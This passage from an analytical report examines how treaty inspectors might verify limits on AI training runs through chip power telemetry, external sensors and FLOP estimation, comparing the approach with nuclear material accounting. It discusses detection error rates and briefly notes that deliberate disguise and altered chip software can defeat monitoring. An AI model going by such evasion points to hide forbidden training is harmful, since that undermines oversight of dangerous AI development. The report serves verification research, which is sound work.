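Saved records can partly replace the missing stock. Under Shavit's design, a chip used in a forbidden run would keep copies of the model it was training. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP spread over a month would need about 965 of the 10,000 accelerators in the earlier example. Inspectors who picked 30 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, but only if each chip used in the run kept a genuine record. Rerunning declared work can confirm what the operator declared, but it is less help here because it can't reveal work the operator left out.

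Computation also has many more innocent uses than plutonium. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calls it much more "dual-use" than nuclear material. Eight kilograms of plutonium in the wrong place is alarming whatever the explanation, but 200,000 unexplained chip-hours might come from a weather simulation that the operator forgot to declare. Shavit notes that training a helpful model takes the same hardware as training one for criminal use, and that the two differ at most in their code and data. Inspectors are unlikely to be able to tell them apart from power readings.

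A model trained in a forbidden run is also harder to recover than stolen plutonium, which is a physical object that somebody still has to hide and turn into a weapon. Shavit warns that once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. Detecting the run after it finishes may deter future violations but may not undo the harm already done. Inspectors would therefore need to detect a forbidden run within days, because a yearly or even monthly balance would reveal it too late.

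Nobody has agreed on a counterpart of the 8 kg. The draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, while an American executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report training above 10²⁶. A ban and a reporting rule need not use the same threshold, but a hundredfold gap shows how unsettled the question is. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they call their own numbers guesses. The unit also needs a definition, because chips do more operations per second when they use less precise numbers. Their draft counts either the actual operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

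### The arguments for and against telemetry

Supporters see automatic readings (telemetry) as a way to let countries keep using their chips. Scher and colleagues see two options, either having no AI chips or verifying that nobody uses them for forbidden training, and they think monitoring is feasible. Baker and colleagues add that external sensors can be fitted to existing chips and do not depend on a manufacturer that one side distrusts. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) are similarly optimistic that outsiders can verify and audit limits on developing the most advanced AI.

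Inspectors could also visit in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready to use now, but points out that it takes a lot of labor and can't be continuous. A site that can finish a forbidden run in three days could do so between visits, which is probably the strongest practical reason for wanting sensors.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen. This objection does not apply to measuring power or counting chips, which are physical measurements, but it is a fair objection to treating a FLOP limit as a measure of danger. Baker and colleagues agree that choosing rules that make AI safer is an unsolved problem.

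Scher and colleagues, who propose such monitoring, expect power, heat and network readings from outside a data center to give only "some clues", so they would add cameras, inspectors and devices on the chips. They also think inference is much harder to police than training. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence through ordinary use, but they warned that monitoring would get harder as models improved. More than a year of AI progress since then has made that judgment less reliable.

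Baker and colleagues think external sensors are suitable when a small undeclared share of computation is tolerable. That share becomes more dangerous as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. If a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today takes 10²³ in a few years, the same 10% error at the same data center could hide the training of ten such models.

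## How well do power and utilization readings reveal what AI chips are doing?

During inference, a chip passes text through the model once to produce an answer. During training, it also works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari therefore expect training to use about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

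A power meter measures energy per second, so it may not distinguish training from answering questions. Training uses more energy per word, but a chip answering questions at full speed can draw as much power because it processes more text each second. Inspectors also need to look at how chips use their memory and how their activity changes over time.

Training requires memory for the model, intermediate results and a proposed change for every parameter. Inference mostly needs memory for the model and the text being processed. In the first phase of inference, the model processes the prompt, and its speed is limited by the chip's arithmetic. This phase looks much more like training than the second, in which the model generates an answer and is limited by how fast the memory can supply the parameters.

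Power use also follows a regular cycle during large training runs. Thousands of chips work on the same step, exchange their results and then start the next step together. Power is high while they compute and drops while they communicate, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* puts the length of this cycle at about a second. Inference requests arrive at irregular times, so the power they draw usually varies without a regular cycle.

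The rhythm matters because a single number often fits both training and other work. Rahman and Tajdari compared setups by how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Of the 286 setups that were not training, 101 fell within the range for training.

### Measured power on H100 systems

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power drawn by a server with eight H100 accelerators. The manufacturer rated the server at 10.2 kW, but it never drew more than about 8.5 kW. It typically drew 7.92 kW while training a language model with 13 billion parameters, and 7.97 kW during a stress test that kept the accelerators multiplying numbers for no purpose, so average power could not distinguish the two.

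Energy use also doesn't directly measure how many operations the chips performed. The team trained an image-recognition model twice, on the same pictures and for the same number of passes through them. With 512 pictures in each batch, training took almost 27 hours and used 123 kWh. With 4,096 in each batch, it took about five hours and used 30 kWh. Both runs required nearly the same amount of arithmetic, but the chips were busy 36% of the time in the first and 77% in the second. Subtracting the 1.86 kW that the server draws when idle still leaves about 73 kWh for the first run and 20 kWh for the second.

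Latif and colleagues recorded power once a minute, which is too slow to show a one-second rhythm. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues recorded it ten times a second in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), on up to 16 servers with four H100s each. When they adapted a 70-billion-parameter language model to a new task, power climbed for about three minutes while the job loaded. It then rose and fell rapidly as the chips alternated between computing and exchanging data. The swings were more pronounced with more servers. When they trained an image generator on 16 servers, power varied between about 12 and 48 kW, particularly when the job paused to generate test images.

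During inference, one server's power draw leveled off at about 2.9 kW before requests reached 100 a second, although its text output kept increasing at higher request rates. Once power had leveled off, inspectors could tell from it that the server was busy but not how much work it was doing.

Both teams took their measurements to help people plan electricity supplies, so nobody was trying to hide anything. Public data from larger systems are still scarce. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), an open collection of power recordings, confirms that the pattern depends on the model, the hardware and the settings for serving users. It does not yet include training across several servers or measurements of whole facilities.

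### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means inferring from telemetry what kind of job a chip is running. In one of the broadest tests of it so far, Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 different jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data center accelerator. The 1,404 runs took about 117 chip-hours in total. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

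They recorded the nine built-in readings, including clock speeds and data traffic, once a second. Their software divided the recordings into 30-second intervals and calculated 166 features for each one, such as the average power, how much the power varied and how closely it repeated after a few seconds. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classified each interval. Each tree applied a series of yes-or-no tests to the features to reach a classification, and the forest chose the most common one. The tests came from training the trees on labeled examples.

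The researchers tested the software on runs that it had not learned from.

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | Share of all intervals that the software labeled correctly |
| Recall | 98.9% | Share of training intervals that it flagged as training |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Share of other intervals that it wrongly flagged |
| Precision | 97.4% | Share of its flags that were correct |

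Shortening the intervals to five seconds barely changed the accuracy. The software also worked well on an unfamiliar chip if it had been trained on a good variety of others. After training on eight chip models, it classified ordinary jobs on the ninth with at least 99.4% accuracy.

The classifier was less accurate when it was trained on only one chip model. Accuracy stayed above 90% when it was trained on one data center chip and tested on another. When it was trained on a laptop or desktop chip, its accuracy on data center chips often fell below 50%. Rahman and Tajdari consider this unimportant because a regulator could collect examples from many chips. That seems reasonable for Nvidia's products, but they tested no chips from AMD, Huawei or Google.

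They also used at most eight chips at a time, all in one machine. They expect training on larger clusters to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much. The swings that Vercellino and colleagues measured on 64 chips support this, but nobody has tested the classifier at that scale.

All these results depend on nobody falsifying the readings. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with a meter at the wall socket. In ordinary jobs, the power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the chip reported. So the built-in sensor tracks real changes in power reasonably well, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would still do so if the chip's owner had altered its software.

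Monfared and colleagues address that case in *Detecting ML training under untrusted host and device via timing and memory observables* (2026). According to Rahman and Tajdari, Monfared's team looks for signs of training in timing and memory behavior that remain informative even when inspectors can trust neither the chip nor the computer it is in. This could reduce the need for special hardware, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that the tests still run on the operator's own equipment, so the problem of trust is not completely solved.

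### What a flag is worth

The 97.4% precision in the table applies only to a set of recordings like the researchers', in which more than half of the intervals were training. At a site that has declared only inference, training should be rare or absent, so a much larger share of the flags will be wrong.

If inspectors monitored 10,000 intervals and 1% of them, or 100, contained training, the software's recall of 98.9% means it would flag about 99 of these. It would also wrongly flag 3.06% of the other 9,900 intervals, or about 303. Only about a quarter of the 402 flags would be correct.

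| Share of intervals that are training | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

The software is equally accurate at recognizing training in every row. Only the amount of training changes.

The number of false alarms is also a problem. A site with 10,000 chips produces 28.8 million half-minute intervals a day. If the site is honest, a false-positive rate of 3.06% means about 880,000 false alarms a day, whereas even a few hundred a year would be a burden at Rokkasho.

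Inspectors could raise an alarm only when at least three intervals in a group of five were flagged, instead of investigating each flag separately. If the errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 3.06% to about 0.03% per group, and the software would still catch almost all training that lasted for the whole group. In the example with 1% training, about 97% of the alarms would then be correct.

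But the errors are probably not independent. If the software misclassifies a certain kind of inference as training, it will tend to do the same in the next interval and on every other chip doing that job. Repeating the test won't remove this error, just as averaging more readings from a tank doesn't remove an error in its calibration.

The software gives a probability of training rather than a yes or no, so inspectors can also choose how high that probability must be before an interval is flagged. A cloud company that doesn't want to accuse customers wrongly might set a high threshold, while a treaty inspector might set a lower one and accept more false alarms to miss less training.

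### Readings from outside the chip

An external sensor avoids the need to trust the chip's own readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. They measured the current about ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time, while the chip trained or ran 17 AI models. They also recorded 25 cases without AI work, including an idle chip. According to Kimpson, their classifier identified training with 97% accuracy on model families it had not seen before.

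Kimpson then tried two published versions of this classifier, trained on different sets of examples, on his own recordings from an H200. For intervals when a model was processing prompts, one version labeled only 2.4% as training, but the other labeled all of them that way. Inspectors could not have told in advance from either version which result to expect.

His alternative, which learns only from recordings of permitted work, flagged at least 99.9% of the training intervals. It detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training on the test day, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour.

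Even that rate is uncertain, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms during that half hour of inference, but a test that short can't rule out six an hour. The experiment also used only one small model, with 168 million parameters, and a commercial data center would have far more kinds of permitted work to record.

Those recordings would have to include idle time and cover every permitted job on several days. When Kimpson left idle time out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. When he used recordings from a few minutes of one day, it flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

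A single meter for the whole site would produce far fewer alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tests this idea on simulated data by looking for the one-second rhythm. That rhythm drifts as chips slow down, overheat or wait for one another. A simple test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of training runs without drift, but only 23% with moderate drift. A method that follows the rhythm as it changes detected at least 96% even with strong drift, using five minutes of data at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

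A meter that only totals the electricity used is too slow for this. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When readings were averaged over a full second, the rises and falls in power largely canceled out and detection dropped to 32%.

A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute interval still means about three false alarms a day. The paper reduces this by combining evidence over time. For each interval, the software calculates p, the proportion of intervals without a large training run that would look at least as much like training. It then updates a running score:

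score(new) = score(old) × 1 / (2√p)

An ordinary interval with p = 0.5 multiplies the score by 0.71, while a suspicious one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. The alarm sounds when the score passes 1,000. Starting from 1, five intervals in a row at p = 0.01 would raise the score to 3,125 and set off the alarm within 25 minutes. Simulations of 2,000 days without a large training run produced three false alarms, or about one every two years.

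That number would be manageable for inspectors, but it depends on how realistic the simulation is. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers had to construct the simulated inference themselves. The method also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself. Inference that processes large batches one after another could have a similar cycle, as could the circuits that control a chip's power.

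### Estimating how much computation ran

Checking an agreement that limits the size of training runs also requires knowing how many operations a run used, because a permitted run and a forbidden one may both look like training. In a 2026 experiment, researchers tried to estimate this number on two Nvidia V100s, an older data center chip.

The experimenter wrote a program that trained language models of many shapes and sizes. From 91 configurations, he kept the 88 that used both chips at least 80% of the time, since a real developer would want to keep the chips busy, and ran each one ten times. He calibrated the estimator on two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits. He knew what calculations the program performed, so he could compare each estimate with the true number of operations.

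The first estimator used three signals: power, memory activity and traffic between the two chips. It started with the energy used above the idle level, subtracted the energy spent on other things, and divided the rest by the energy per operation:

FLOP = (net energy − memory energy − traffic energy − overhead power × time) / energy per operation

The formula's median error was 15.1%. With power as the only signal, it fell to 12.9%. A small neural network, which can represent more complicated relationships than the formula, reduced it to 10.4%.

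The formula worked better with less information because the extra signals add little that is new, yet they require fitting more constants to the same few dozen examples. The formula can then end up fitting chance variations rather than real effects. The signals add little because the power reading already includes the energy spent on moving data, and when the chips are fully busy, memory activity and traffic tend to rise and fall with the amount of computation. The memory signal was also crude, since it showed how often the memory was active rather than how much data it moved, and the estimate relied on the assumption that data always moved at the maximum speed.

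The extra signals may still be useful. The neural network used all three and gave the best results, but it differed from the power-only formula in both its inputs and its mathematics, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the improvement.

Deliberate disguise lowered accuracy in both this experiment and Rahman and Tajdari's.

Two V100s are also very different from a large cluster. Even at top speed, they would need more than a century to do 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The models had to fit into 16 GB of memory on each chip and trained on random text. The two chips exchanged data over a direct link, whereas a large cluster has several layers of network and divides the work in more complicated ways. An earlier version of the formula had a median error below 10% on a single small computer, so the one increase in scale so far was not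 encouraging.

Every job also used the same 16-bit number format, which probably helped. On the A100, the V100's successor, Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 between number formats and by a factor of 1.88 depending on the values the chip multiplied. An estimator calibrated on one kind of work could therefore be badly wrong about another.

Kimpson and colleagues also calculated a worst case. Even if inspectors know the declared work and its number format, the total energy may not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of what the chip could do in that format. The figure can exceed 100% because chips are faster in some formats than in others. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work under known conditions, the worst case fell to 5.9%. The V100 result is compatible with these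 figures because it describes typical errors on one kind of job, run without any attempt to deceive.

If the errors follow a bell curve, a median error of 10.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15%. In the earlier example, the balance of chip use at a 10,000-chip site needed a standard deviation of about 3% to detect a run of 10²⁴ operations in a month. If the site ran 28 jobs of equal size with independent errors, the error in the total would shrink to about 3%, but it would not shrink if the estimator had the energy per operation wrong in the same way for every job.

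### Why 10% and 0.05% are not comparable

The 10% error on the V100s is about 200 times the 0.05% error of Rokkasho's best gauges, but the two figures describe different steps. The gauges' error is in measuring liquid volume, while the V100 error is in a quantity the experimenter inferred from electrical power.

| | Plutonium solution | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Volume, to 0.05% on the best tanks during commissioning | Power, to about 5% with Nvidia's built-in sensors |
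| Quantity that matters for a limit | Plutonium, to 1–2% with a laboratory sample | Operations, with a median error of 10.4% on two V100s |

The 5% figure comes from Vercellino and colleagues, who cite Nvidia's documentation and a separate test. The built-in power readings are about 100 times less precise than the best tank gauges, and the estimate of operations is roughly five to ten times less precise than the estimate of plutonium. The second comparison is rough because it compares a median error across many different jobs with the uncertainty of a measurement on one tank.

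Better power meters would be easy to buy but would not help much. Even if the full 5% meter error were random and independent of the other errors, removing it would only reduce the standard deviation of the FLOP estimate from about 15.4% to 14.6%. Most of the error comes from converting energy to operations. The energy per operation can change with every new job, whereas a tank's calibration hardly changes.

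The classifier's 98.2% accuracy is the share of labels it got right, not a measurement error, so it belongs in neither row. The classifier's closest equivalent in a reprocessing plant is the software that labels a tank as waiting, filling or emptying.
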